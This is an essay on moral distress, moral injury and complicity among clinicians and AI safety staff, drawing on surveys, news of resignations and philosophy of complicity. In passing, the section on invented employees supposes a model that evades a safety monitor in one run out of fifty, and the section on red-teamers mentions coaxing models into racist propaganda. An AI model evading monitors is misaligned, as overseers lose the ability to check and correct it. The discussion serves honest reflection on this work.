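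In *Physicians' Distress Related to Moral Issues and Mental Health* (2023), doctors' moral distress fell in the three months after a wave of COVID-19, while their burnout and moral injury persisted. The moral injury might be left over from the earlier distress, but a single follow-up can't show whether baseline distress rises with each episode.

Researchers sometimes claim support for the crescendo model on weaker evidence. *Moral distress and turnover intention in deceased donor organ procurement teams* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.52 between moral distress and the intention to leave in a survey of Serbian teams, and calls its findings "consistent with" a crescendo. The findings are equally consistent with a steady level of distress that makes some people want to leave. Repeated exposure may also teach people to cope. In *Moral distress in healthcare professionals working with motor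 neuron disease* (2026), 67 percent of respondents recognized moral distress in their work, but its intensity was generally low. The crescendo is plausible for some people, but nobody seems to have shown that it is the usual pattern.

### Measuring moral distress

The Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals lists 27 situations. For each one, the respondent rates how often it happens and how distressing it is, both from 0 to 4. The researcher multiplies the two ratings and adds up the products, so the total can run from 0 to 432, as *Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians* (2026) explains. An invented nurse might answer four of the questions like this:

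| Situation | Frequency | Distress | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing aggressive treatment of a person who will probably die anyway, when nobody will decide to stop it | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Paperwork that compromises patient care | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Pressure to do nothing about a colleague's unreported error | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Having to care for patients she isn't qualified to care for | 0 | 4 | 0 |

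These four situations give her 20 points. If she rated each of the other 23 at 2 for frequency and 2 for distress, they would add 92, for a total of 112.

Multiplying makes sense for measuring a constant burden. But a cover-up that still horrifies the nurse adds no more to her total than paperwork that mildly annoys her every day. Someone with a single terrible experience could therefore get a low score, even though one such experience can cause a moral injury.

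Some of the situations also have little to do with a blocked moral judgment. A survey copy of the *Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (MMD-HP)* includes feeling unsafe or bullied among colleagues, which is distressing but not necessarily a moral problem for the victim. *Moral Distress: What Are We Measuring?* (2022) argues that the main questionnaires can't establish whether a respondent's distress is really moral, or whether she has the facts right. A nurse who badly misjudges a patient's chances will score as high as one who judges them correctly.

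*Enhancing Understanding of Moral Distress* (Epstein, Whitehead and colleagues, 2019) tested the measure's validity using 653 responses collected over three weeks from nurses, physicians and other staff at two academic medical centers. Nurses' scores averaged 112.3 and physicians' 96.3. Staff who rated their hospital's ethical climate higher tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.55).

The largest difference was between people considering leaving their jobs, who averaged 168.4, and those who were not, who averaged 94.3. Scores varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of 75.8 and 61.2, so a high score is a poor guide to what any one person will do. Because Epstein and colleagues surveyed people only once, they can't show that the distress came before the wish to leave. The survey copy ends by asking whether respondents have considered leaving "because of moral distress".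 If the validation study worded its question similarly, the wording itself created some of the link, since people could answer yes only if they blamed moral distress.

Considering leaving a job is also different from leaving it. *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons Specialized in Oncology Care* (2026) reports that, of 45 cancer surgeons, eight had considered leaving an earlier position because of moral distress and three had left one.

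### Burnout, moral distress and moral injury

Burnout is a syndrome of emotional exhaustion, detachment from the people one serves, and a feeling of accomplishing little. A nurse can burn out after a winter of double shifts even if she approved of every treatment she gave. Another nurse, well rested and fond of her job, can have moral distress after one afternoon with a patient like Mr. J. If years later she still thinks of herself as a torturer and can't trust a hospital, that starts to look like moral injury.

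The British Medical Association treats moral distress and moral injury as stages. *Moral injury in clinical and academic medicine* (2026) quotes its definitions, under which moral injury arises when sustained moral distress impairs a person's functioning or causes longer-term psychological harm. This fits the nurse just described, but under the military definitions, a single act that nobody prevented or compelled can also cause moral injury. A nurse who agreed with the treatment at the time and only later came to see it as cruel could have a moral injury without ever having had moral distress in Jameton's sense.

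In practice the three overlap. *Reframing Clinician Distress* (Dean, Talbot and Dean, 2019) argues that the label "burnout" has misled people about the cause. Clinicians promise to put patients first, but they face competing demands from insurers, hospital managers, records software and productivity targets. Each decision against a patient's interests hurts a little, and the hurts add up to moral injury. On this account, calling the problem burnout suggests that the clinician lacks resilience, so employers offer yoga and mindfulness, which do little for a doctor whose patient has just been refused approval for chemotherapy. Dean, Talbot and Dean want to change the business of medicine instead.

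They are right about yoga, but they describe moral injury in health care as knowing what patients need and being unable to provide it because of constraints beyond one's control, which is nearly Jameton's definition of moral distress. Part of their proposal therefore gives an existing idea a more alarming name. They also don't measure how much burnout is really moral injury.

Describing people as burned out doesn't have to mean blaming them. Freudenberger's 1975 definition traces burnout to "excessive demands" at work. Hospitals have reduced it by cutting doctors' hours and hiring scribes to take notes, as well as by teaching people to manage stress.

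Dean has since moved to a more moderate position. *Moral Injury in Health Care* (Dean, Morris and colleagues, 2024) treats burnout and moral injury as separate routes to distress that can affect each other. Relentless demands lead to burnout, which shorter hours may relieve, while moral injury comes from superiors or policies that make clinicians act against their patients. Dean, Morris and colleagues say that a clinician who feels trapped by moral injury may become exhausted, ineffective and detached, which are also the hallmarks of burnout. A high score on a burnout questionnaire therefore can't identify the cause, so someone has to ask what happened at work.

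Dean, Morris and colleagues give the example of Ray Brovont, an emergency physician at a hospital that had only one such doctor on duty at a time and also expected that doctor to resuscitate patients elsewhere in the building. He said this was unsafe, and his supervisor refused to pay for a second doctor. Rest would not have helped the patients waiting in the emergency department. Dean, Morris and colleagues say Brovont avoided moral injury by speaking up, but they give no evidence about his mental health. They add that clinicians who stay silent choose complicity with corporate greed. This puts some of the blame back on the individual, which the 2019 article was meant to avoid.

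Some readers objected to applying a soldiers' term to clinicians. Elspeth Cameron Ritchie had been an army psychiatrist in Somalia and Iraq and later worked on an inpatient psychiatric ward. In *Letters* (2019), she accepted that clinicians may feel guilty when they can't do enough for patients, but doubted that this was on the level of combat and "having numerous comrades killed or maimed". One can reply that the term PTSD was also extended from veterans to other people, and that a doctor may face smaller wrongs every week for decades. This is a fair defense, but researchers would still have to show that many small wrongs do the same kind of harm as one very large one.

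Ray (2024), in *We Are Not Okay*, applies the term beyond clinicians, arguing that moral injury is an inevitable part of the job for bioethicists, who keep teaching and publishing while they watch wars, poverty and discrimination. She thinks people in every profession are susceptible, including landscapers and custodians who know that the world is not OK. Their distress may be real, but Dean, Talbot and Dean chose the term so that hospitals would look for the policy that was hurting their staff, and no employer could find such a policy behind distress about the state of the world.

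## Whether these concepts fit AI safety staff

Researchers have extended the concepts of moral injury and moral distress from soldiers and nurses to many other jobs, but searches found no survey or interview study of either among safety staff at frontier AI companies. A company may have studied its own employees without publishing the results. Outsiders have to rely on news reports, surveys of broader groups and research on related jobs. Even *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work in industry, left the emotional experience of that work to future research, though it noted how much the work relied on "aggressive personal initiative and emotional labor".

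### What people in the field have reported

The closest thing to direct evidence is a Financial Times report of 22 September 2026, which the Korean broadcaster SBS summarized in *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*. According to that summary, several employees of AISI, the British government institute that tests unreleased models, had taken sick leave for stress and were getting counseling. A Google DeepMind employee said that making AI safer felt like an impossible task, and that many people were resigning or going on leave for their mental health. The employee attributed this partly to a sense of losing control and partly to a sense of making something truly harmful.

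The sense of making something harmful resembles moral injury as Litz and colleagues define it, since it concerns a person's own part in a wrong. But it comes from one anonymous employee's account, and nobody counted the "many people". The AISI cases suggest a different explanation. AISI doesn't build or sell the models it tests, so its staff can hardly feel guilty about their employer's products. The newspaper's sources blamed crowded testing schedules and worry about how fast AI is advancing and spreading. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian account of the same report, quotes a former AISI employee who also blamed the culture, saying that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can make for a stressful and sometimes toxic workplace.

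A few people have spoken under their own names. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote to colleagues that the world was in danger and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on their values. Of these statements, his is closest to Jameton's moral distress, though the words SBS reports don't mention a particular action that anyone prevented. Hieu Pham, who left OpenAI the same year, said that the damage to mental health from building something extremely intelligent is real and frightening. He was describing strain from the work, which could be severe even for someone who thought the work entirely right.

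The best figures come from a survey by Spencer Greenberg's team, which he discussed in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Respondents worked on AI, other risks of human extinction, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and the podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, puts the sample at about 80. Of those who answered, 68 percent found it hard to switch off from work, 59 percent had some experience of burnout, 56 percent reported guilt, and 45 percent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

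Most of the guilt may have little to do with complicity. One respondent explained that there is always more need than anyone can meet, so "no amount of work registers as enough". Someone with this kind of guilt feels bad about taking Sunday off, whereas someone who felt complicit in her company's conduct might feel worse after a productive week, because she would have contributed more to it. The sample mixes people who work on AI with people who work on factory farming, so it can't show how common any of these problems are among safety staff at AI companies.

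A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety argues in *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* that they have patterns of problems specific to their field. That may be right, but therapists mostly see people who are already struggling, and long hours and insecure jobs cause many similar problems among young academics.

### Red-teamers, moderators and other AI workers

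Red-teamers attack models to find their faults. A red-teamer might pose as a white supremacist, coax a model into writing racist propaganda, record how harmful the result is, and start again. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who have done this work, wrote in the Boston Globe about a dead face they expected to remember for far too long.

Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming can damage mental health, mainly by comparing it with acting, therapy, conflict photography and content moderation. Their evidence about red-teamers themselves comes from earlier work, especially an interview study by Zhang and colleagues (2024), which found moral injury, guilt, nightmares and constant alertness to danger. But red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. The two groups may have handled very different material, so we can conclude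 little from this difference.

Pendse and colleagues think red-teaming can be worse than content moderation because a red-teamer helps to create the material. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. Participants knew she wasn't real, yet they showed physical signs of stress. This is decent evidence that harming an imaginary person can upset someone, but a racing heart during an experiment is very different from lasting shame.

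Some of this may apply to safety staff. Content moderators have described wondering whether being able to do the work meant that something was wrong with them, and a researcher who spends her days inventing attacks might wonder the same. The main cause of distress is different, though. The red-teamer may have nightmares about the material even if she admires her employer. Ruth, who tests models for hacking ability, mostly reads code and logs that aren't disturbing, but she is troubled by doubt about whether her company is going too fast. An employer can help the red-teamer by rotating her tasks and paying for therapy, but neither would resolve Ruth's doubt.

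Writing on platform safety comes closer to Ruth's problem. In *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) think that moral injury among the teams who protect users of online services from abuse often comes from seeing a harm that the company could reduce and watching the company decide to do something else. They also describe people who win praise or promotion for work that they suspect is bad for humanity. Both situations could easily arise at an AI company.

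But Skeadas and colleagues claim too much in their opinion piece. They call moral injury a recurring condition of trust and safety work without presenting any data of their own. They also state that at least half of combat veterans show signs of moral injury, but Litz and colleagues think fewer than half have even had an experience that could cause it. Skeadas and colleagues' call for research on trust and safety teams is reasonable, and such research would make just as much sense for safety staff at AI companies.

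Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine people who build, manage or regulate AI systems and compared their accounts with documents. Her subject was algorithmic bias, with moral fatigue as a supplementary theme. The practitioners described having to justify fairness work to organizations driven by deadlines, budgets and performance figures, and said that good intentions weakened as projects sped up. Jameton described nurses under similar constraints. Nine interviews can't show how common this experience is, however. People who work on bias are also usually dealing with harms that have already reached someone, such as a patient whom a hospital's software ranked too low, whereas safety staff who fear a catastrophe are worried about something that hasn't happened.

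### Four employees

Nobody has measured moral injury in safety staff directly, so this section uses four invented employees to check whether the definitions could apply to them. These cases can show only whether an event could cause moral injury, because whether it did would depend on how each employee was doing years later.

| Employee | A serious wrong, in the person's own eyes (Litz) | A betrayal by someone in authority, with high stakes (Shay) | Kept from doing what seems right (Jameton) |
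| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth, whose warning is overruled before a release | Yes, if she thinks the release seriously wrong | Only if the decision was dishonest or broke a shared rule | Yes, if she is convinced |
| Tomas, whose safety method makes the product more profitable | Only if he thinks speeding up AI is seriously wrong | No | No |
| Priya, who learns of a harm afterwards | Yes, though perhaps not her own | Only if a superior hid the danger | No |
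| Daniel, who fears a catastrophe that has not happened | Possibly the risk-taking, but not the catastrophe | Possibly, if leaders are reckless | Possibly |

Suppose Ruth finds that a new model evades her monitor in one run out of fifty. She asks for three more weeks to fix the problem. The executive in charge accepts her figures, decides that the remaining risk is tolerable and releases the model on time.

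If Ruth is convinced that the release is wrong, she has moral distress in Jameton's sense. But she may only think it unwise. To tell which, she could ask herself what she would think of a friend who had made the same decision. If she would think he got a hard call wrong, she has an ordinary disagreement with her employer, the kind engineers have before many launches. If she would think less of him, her distress is probably moral. Even then, an executive who weighs a warning honestly and gets the answer wrong hasn't betrayed anyone in Shay's sense, though one who hid her report from the board would have.

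Real disputes are harder to classify. CNN (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had fired her for discriminating against a male employee, an allegation she called "absolutely false", and that the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised. An outsider can't tell from this account whether she saw the launch as a serious wrong or as a bad product decision, let alone whether it did her lasting harm.

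Tomas has found a way to train models to refuse bomb recipes without also refusing chemistry homework. Schools and hospitals sign up, the extra revenue helps to pay for a larger model that frightens him, and his manager promotes him. Nobody stopped Tomas from doing what he thought was right, and nobody betrayed him. He doesn't know whether he has helped to cause something terrible or prevented a bombing. Jameton would probably have called this moral uncertainty. Under Campbell, Ulrich and Grady's broader definition, it would be moral distress if he felt bad about himself for being involved. That definition fits in one respect, because the promotion that Tomas should enjoy is making him feel worse. But the narrower term is more useful for working out what might help. A good estimate of how far his method has sped the company up could help Tomas. Another estimate wouldn't help Ruth, because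 she already has her figures and it wouldn't delay the release.

Priya tested a model carefully and approved it. Eight months later she reads that criminals used it to shut down a hospital's computers, and that a patient died in an ambulance on the way to another hospital. She did what she thought was right, so Jameton's definition doesn't fit. Her experience does fit Litz and colleagues' list of potentially morally injurious experiences, which includes learning about a wrong after the event. The criminals clearly did wrong, but whether Priya did depends on how good her tests were. If they were as thorough as anyone could have made them, she has had terrible luck, like the psychiatrist whose patient died of an overdose. If she then finds an email showing that her director knew of the weakness and cut it from her report, Shay's definition fits as well.

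Priya's case is the strongest of the four for moral injury because it involves a real victim and a decision she can replay for years, as the soldier at the checkpoint does. Staff who helped prepare the 2026 hacking tests may have been in a milder version of her position when they learned that models had broken into real companies' systems.

### Harm that has not happened

Daniel works on safeguards. He thinks there is a one in ten chance that models like his employer's will kill everyone within a decade, and he wakes at four most mornings. Real researchers have expressed similar fears. *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Josh Engels, who recently left the company's AGI safety team, warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports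 that Bilal Chughtai also resigned from Google DeepMind and warned that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research. Both warnings concern a danger to the world, and neither is evidence of moral injury.

Litz's and Shay's definitions both refer to something that has already happened, so Daniel can't have caused, witnessed or failed to prevent an extinction that may never happen. On this view he is afraid, and calling his fear a moral injury overstates how much it shows about his employer.

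Taking a serious risk with other people's lives is arguably already a wrong. A drunk driver who hits nobody has still wronged the people he passed. If Daniel believes that his company is exposing billions of people to danger without asking them, then he believes that he works for people who are committing a serious wrong now. Nothing in Litz's definition rules out moral injury in his case. So exposing people to a serious risk might cause moral injury in Litz's sense, even though wrongdoing that is only anticipated probably can't.

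This reply shows that the concept could apply, but not that such gambles do lasting harm to the people who take part in them. The research on soldiers and nurses can't show that harm either, because it mostly concerns people with actual victims or patients. Crews who spend years ready to launch nuclear missiles would be a better comparison. The virtual-reality experiment offers a little support, since its participants reacted to a victim who didn't exist. But they were giving the shocks at the time, while Daniel is waiting for something that may happen in 2031.

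If somebody proved to Daniel tomorrow that the models were safe and he felt only relief, his distress had been fear. If he kept feeling ashamed of having gambled with strangers' lives, that would look much more like moral injury. Many people would presumably feel both relief and shame.

Researchers would have trouble telling these apart with the usual questionnaires. Daniel might agree with "I have lost faith in humanity", a statement on Litz's outcome scale, because he is frightened and thinks nobody is listening. People can also score well above zero on that scale without having had any morally injurious event. Researchers studying safety staff would therefore need to ask them what exactly they think has already gone wrong, and to measure fear of the future separately. Some people in Greenberg's survey said that their anxiety had fallen once they started working on the problem, so Daniel's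 job may even be reducing his anxiety.

### Pay and the freedom to leave

Many people will find it hard to feel sorry for safety staff. A Kenyan moderator who labels violent and sexual content for as little as a couple of dollars an hour has far less choice about her work than a researcher with millions of dollars in shares, who can resign and live on her savings. Skeadas and colleagues describe lawsuits in which such moderators, employed by the outsourcing company Sama to label material for Meta and OpenAI, cited PTSD, depression and anxiety. If both the moderator and the researcher are said to have moral injury, the term may draw attention and money towards the researcher, who needs them less.

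That is a good reason to study the moderators first, but it doesn't show that the researcher can't be injured. None of the definitions mentions income. Surgeons are well paid, and many of the soldiers in these studies volunteered. Money can also make self-reproach worse, because staying for the shares is harder to justify to oneself than staying to feed one's children.

The freedom to leave matters more, because it weakens the claim that safety staff suffer from constraint. Ruth could quit this afternoon and end her own involvement, but that wouldn't stop the release, just as a nurse's refusal wouldn't stop the treatment of a patient like Mr. J. Ruth still couldn't do what she thinks is right, which is to delay the model.

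Ruth's freedom to leave also changes what she might blame herself for. A conscript can tell himself that he had no choice, and under Litz's model, blaming circumstances should protect him. Ruth would find it harder to tell herself that if something went badly wrong. Moral distress therefore describes her position somewhat less well, but moral injury over her own conduct may be more likely. Leaving is possible in practice. SBS, again summarizing the Financial Times, reports that more than a dozen senior researchers have left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in two years after raising concerns about safety.

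### Disagreement about what is right

Safety staff disagree about whether their companies are doing wrong. Some think building frontier models is the responsible choice, others think it is reckless, and many change their minds. If Ruth's executive sincerely believes a release will save lives, it seems unfair to describe Ruth as the victim of a moral wrong merely because she lost the argument.

Litz's definition allows for this disagreement because the standard is the person's own. Ruth could be injured by a release that her colleagues celebrate. The disagreement is a serious problem for Shay's definition, which requires the betrayal of a standard that the group shares. A company where people openly disagree about the pace of development has no shared standard on that subject to betray. It probably does have some narrower ones, since almost everyone at a safety-minded company would agree that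 managers shouldn't falsify test results or punish people for reporting a danger. Shay's definition fits violations of those rules much better than it fits the decision to build powerful AI at all.

Disagreement can also leave a person isolated. The Conversation's *When your workplace doesn’t match your ethical outlook* (2026) describes how moral injury at work can take the form of intense isolation, when an employee thinks the company is doing wrong and nobody is doing anything about it. Isolation alone seems too little to count as moral injury, since a lone dissenter may be mistaken and healthy. But in Litz's model, withdrawal from other people allows shame to last. A researcher who thinks a release was unforgivable would have few people at work to tell if their colleagues all regarded it as a success.

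## When contributing to a company makes a person complicit

A researcher who thinks her company has released something dangerous may ask how much of the wrong is hers. Complicity depends on what she contributed to someone else's wrong. She can't judge it by how bad she feels, because a complicit person may feel no distress.

Suppose an executive at an AI company hides a bad test result from the board and releases the model. An engineer who edits the test log for him, knowing why he wants it edited, is complicit. A second executive who planned the deception with him is more than a contributor, because the wrong is as much hers as his. The engineer's officemate, who finds out a month later, isn't complicit, however guilty she feels. Neither is the engineer's husband, whose only connection to the deception is his marriage.

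Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that some ways of being involved in wrongdoing are worse than others. Lepora is a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the book starts from humanitarian ethics (Slim, 2014). Food that aid workers bring to a refugee camp, for example, may also feed the militia that controls it. In a later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin reserve the word "complicity" for secondary contributions that help to cause someone else's wrong, or at least could. People who commit a wrong together are all principals, and each bears full responsibility. Someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past may have done nothing to bring it about, and so isn't complicit in it.

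A person can be complicit only if there is a wrong to contribute to. If building frontier AI is the most responsible course open to a careful company, its safety staff can be complicit only in particular misdeeds, such as hiding a test result. But if it is wrong to expose billions of people to a serious risk without asking them, the remaining question is how far responsibility extends beyond the executives who chose to take that risk.

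### Taking part without making a difference

*Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk by the philosopher, describes how two assumptions that most people make about accountability fail for groups. The assumptions are that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled it. Nearly every airman in the February 1945 bombing of Dresden could truthfully say that the city would have burned without him. If that excused them, almost nobody would be accountable for the fire.

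Kutz concludes that a person who intentionally takes part in what a group does is accountable for it, regardless of how much difference he made. In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) argues that an accomplice in criminal law need not have caused any part of the crime, as long as his help could have done so. For example, a lookout at a burglary is still an accomplice if no police car comes, even though the burglars would have got away without him.

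Other philosophers think ordinary causation explains most of these cases. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, compares building a machine that has a 60 percent chance of killing an enemy with asking a friend to kill him, when the friend is equally likely to do it. If the enemy dies, the basis for blame is the same in both cases. Causation fails to explain blame only in cases like the "assassination fund", in which hundreds of criminals send small donations to a villain who wants to hire a hitman, and she receives so much more than she needs that no single donation makes a difference. Bazargan-Forward still holds every donor liable, because each gave on the understanding that she would hire the killer, which made her to some degree the donor's agent.

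This explanation would apply to an investor who funds a company so that it can train a frontier model. It applies less easily to an ordinary employee like Ruth, because she acts for her company, not the other way around.

Kutz's view applies to Ruth more directly. One example in his book is a person who helps design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. Ruth is more like the engineer who designs that car's brakes. Good brakes save lives, but they also help sell the car. The engineer could describe what she takes part in as making the car or as making it safer, and Kutz's principle doesn't obviously settle which description counts.

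In *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, Lawson (2013) would widen the principle from intentional to knowing participation. Ruth could then no longer avoid complicity by choosing the kinder description of her work, since she knows that her monitor helps models reach the market. But the company's cook also knows that he feeds the people who train the models, so the wider principle needs some way to distinguish Ruth from the cook, and both of them from the chief executive.

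### Degrees of complicity

*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* summarizes Lepora and Goodin's minimum conditions for complicity. The person must contribute voluntarily, and must know, or be culpable for not knowing, both that she is contributing and that what she contributes to is wrong. She doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's aims.

Above that threshold, complicity comes in degrees. It depends on how central and how close to the wrong the contribution was, whether anyone could reverse it, whether the person helped with the planning, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for blame:

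blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who opens the safe at gunpoint contributes a good deal to the robbery, but her responsibility is zero, so both halves of the formula equal zero. A teller who opened it for a bribe, and didn't care whether the robbers succeeded, would be to blame only under the first half.

The formula is useful mainly as a checklist, because nobody has a scale for these quantities. Oddly, its second half leaves out the badness of the wrong, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's.

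Safety staff do badly on some of these factors and well on others. They can resign, so their contribution is voluntary. They also know more about the danger than almost anyone, since some of them write the reports on it. A salesman at the same company may sincerely think that talk of catastrophe is hype, but he could not easily claim innocent ignorance after reading his employer's warnings to investors. Ruth does much better on shared purpose than a capabilities engineer who wants the next model to be as powerful as possible. Her contribution is the hardest factor to judge. If the company can't release a model until her team has tested it, she is central to every release, even though her work is to look for reasons to delay one.

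According to reading notes on Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the book calls this kind of blame *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. An aid worker might be complicit with a militia and still be right to keep feeding the people in a camp.

### George and his replacement

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist named George in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His wife has to support him and their small children, which is hard on the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will probably go to someone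 without his scruples, who will push the research along faster.

If only the results matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams accepted this but thought George would be right to refuse. He argued that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do, and that George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is. If George has to give up that opposition whenever somebody else's plans make it useful to do so, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

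Similar ideas appear in medicine. *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, a systematic review, found that 32 of 58 articles discussed complicity and several described acting against one's conscience as self-betrayal. The articles link such acts to guilt, moral distress and burnout. George might therefore also have a practical reason to refuse, if ten years in the laboratory would leave him with something like a moral injury.

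A critic can reply that George is being self-indulgent, because the people killed by the faster chemist's weapons would not care much about George's integrity. The reply is strong if the older man's prediction is reliable. But the older man is recruiting for the job, and George has only his word for how keen the other candidate is and how much sooner the weapons would come.

The older man's argument also relies on replaceability, the idea that taking a job makes little difference if someone else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) calls this argument "not that strong", for two main reasons. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, so if the job is harmful, she could do more harm. The companies' high salaries and fast hiring also suggest that they are short of talent, so hiring her probably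 increases the total work done. The article adds that if a person believes her work would do harm overall, common sense gives her a strong moral reason not to do it, even if someone else would.

The philosopher Gregory Mellema's account of complicity supports this last point. *An ethical defense of safer supply* gives the example of Red, who sells Pat a gun knowing that Pat means to murder Zed. Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere, because Red provided a key ingredient of the murder.

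George's problem differs somewhat from Ruth's. He would be working on something he opposes in order to slow it down, whereas she works on something she believes in, at a company she has doubts about. George is more like a researcher who thinks capabilities work is reckless but takes a capabilities job to keep out someone more reckless. Replaceability matters in Ruth's case too. If she tells herself that her employer would build dangerous models without her, she should also ask how much of her safety work would happen without her.

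### Carlsmith's argument for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gives one of the most detailed public defenses of such a choice. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk now called Coefficient Giving. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he now works on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and behavior Anthropic wants its models to have. His argument goes roughly like this:

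1. Working on the constitution may be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well.
2. Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance.
3. Even if it isn't, he may work there if his own work would do good.
4. The other objections to safety-minded people joining AI companies are real but don't outweigh the case for trying it.
5. So he should try it, and leave if it turns out to be a mistake.

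Carlsmith gives some weight to the objection to the first premise that most of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. But he thinks an obedient model could still do something catastrophic that its instructions failed to rule out, and that the instructions will affect how people can misuse it. He also thinks the work suits him and will teach him how AI development looks from inside. His biggest doubt is whether he could do something more useful elsewhere.

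To support the second premise, he lists things a frontier company can do unusually well, such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting good regulation. He thinks their value exceeds the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race, and he feels worse when he imagines the industry without the company. He says he is less sure of this judgment than he would like. He also distrusts stories in which Anthropic does good at crippling cost to its business. That makes the second premise weaker than it looks, because some of the most valuable things a frontier company could do, such as stopping, would be very expensive.

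The third premise makes this uncertainty matter less. Carlsmith says that whether Anthropic is good on balance is "not a decisive crux" for him. In a footnote he acknowledges the worry that a new employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever her employer is already doing, and so to add to the harm if the employer is harmful. But he thinks a particular person's work can have the opposite effect. He knows people working on AI safety at institutions he considers more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

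He replies to several objections to the fourth premise. Some critics think safety-minded people should work from outside the companies for coordinated limits on AI development. He strongly supports such limits but thinks the world also needs progress in making models safe, and that companies can help bring the limits about. He accepts that Anthropic already employs a large share of the field's talent and that he is adding to the concentration. He also negotiated terms for his public writing and took some precautions against bias. He wrote the essay partly so that nobody would take his joining as a full endorsement.

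Carlsmith puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic could cause human extinction or play an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face that fact. He doesn't think the ordinary benefits of advanced AI, such as better medicine, currently justify the danger. In his view, the only viable justifications for building superintelligence rely on the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk on everyone.

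I think a person can believe all this and consistently take the job, but only if they distinguish between how the world should be arranged and what one company should do in the world as it is. A minister may think that no king should have absolute power and still serve an absolute king in order to restrain him. Carlsmith draws this distinction when he says that a wiser world wouldn't let any company develop superintelligence with today's knowledge, but that it doesn't follow that Anthropic should shut down alone.

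The third premise needs more support, because a person's work can do good without making it permissible for her to join. A doctor in a secret prison might only help her patients, treating their wounds and easing their pain, while the interrogators rely on her to keep the prisoners fit for another session. To justify joining, a person also has to show that her work doesn't serve the wrong itself and that she has no better way of doing the same good.

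Carlsmith accepts that working at a harmful institution may be impermissible even if it has good results. To support the view that such work can be permissible, he relies on his intuition that people he knows, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, are right to do it. The intuition is reasonable, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks those people shouldn't be there either.

One commenter thought Carlsmith's essay read as a case for not working at Anthropic, and complained that it ignored the option of opposing the company, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. The complaint is partly unfair, since Carlsmith discusses working for restraint from outside. But he declines to explain how he compared his own alternatives, so readers can't check the comparison he says worries him most.

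### Ellen's argument against safety work at these companies

Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic should expect to do harm. He gives four reasons:

- Safety researchers can't catch up. They are looking for general ways to contain models while other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the world.
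- Safety work feeds capabilities work. Methods for inspecting and aligning models help to turn them into products, and research on a dangerous ability can inspire someone to build it.
- Competition changes the job. Managers can move a researcher to work she never signed up for, and long hours among well-paid colleagues may cloud her judgment about safety.
- Safety work makes the company look good, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to customers. Ellen calls this "safety-washing".

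If the first reason is right, technical safety research is futile almost anywhere, so it isn't specifically an objection to doing it at a company. The second describes a real effect but not its size. To support the third, Ellen points to Anthropic's pitch to investors for a model ten times more capable. He also passes on a rumor, which he says he couldn't confirm, that Google managers were making safety researchers work on a product.

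The fourth is the most troubling for a good researcher, because better safety work makes the company more convincing. One commenter replied that if Ellen turned down the job, someone less skilled and less worried would take it, and the safety-washing would continue "just marginally less effectively". But this implies that hiring Ellen makes the safety-washing more effective, which is part of her point. The commenter's better argument is that colleagues influence one another, so a company may come to take warnings of disaster seriously if people inside it keep giving them.

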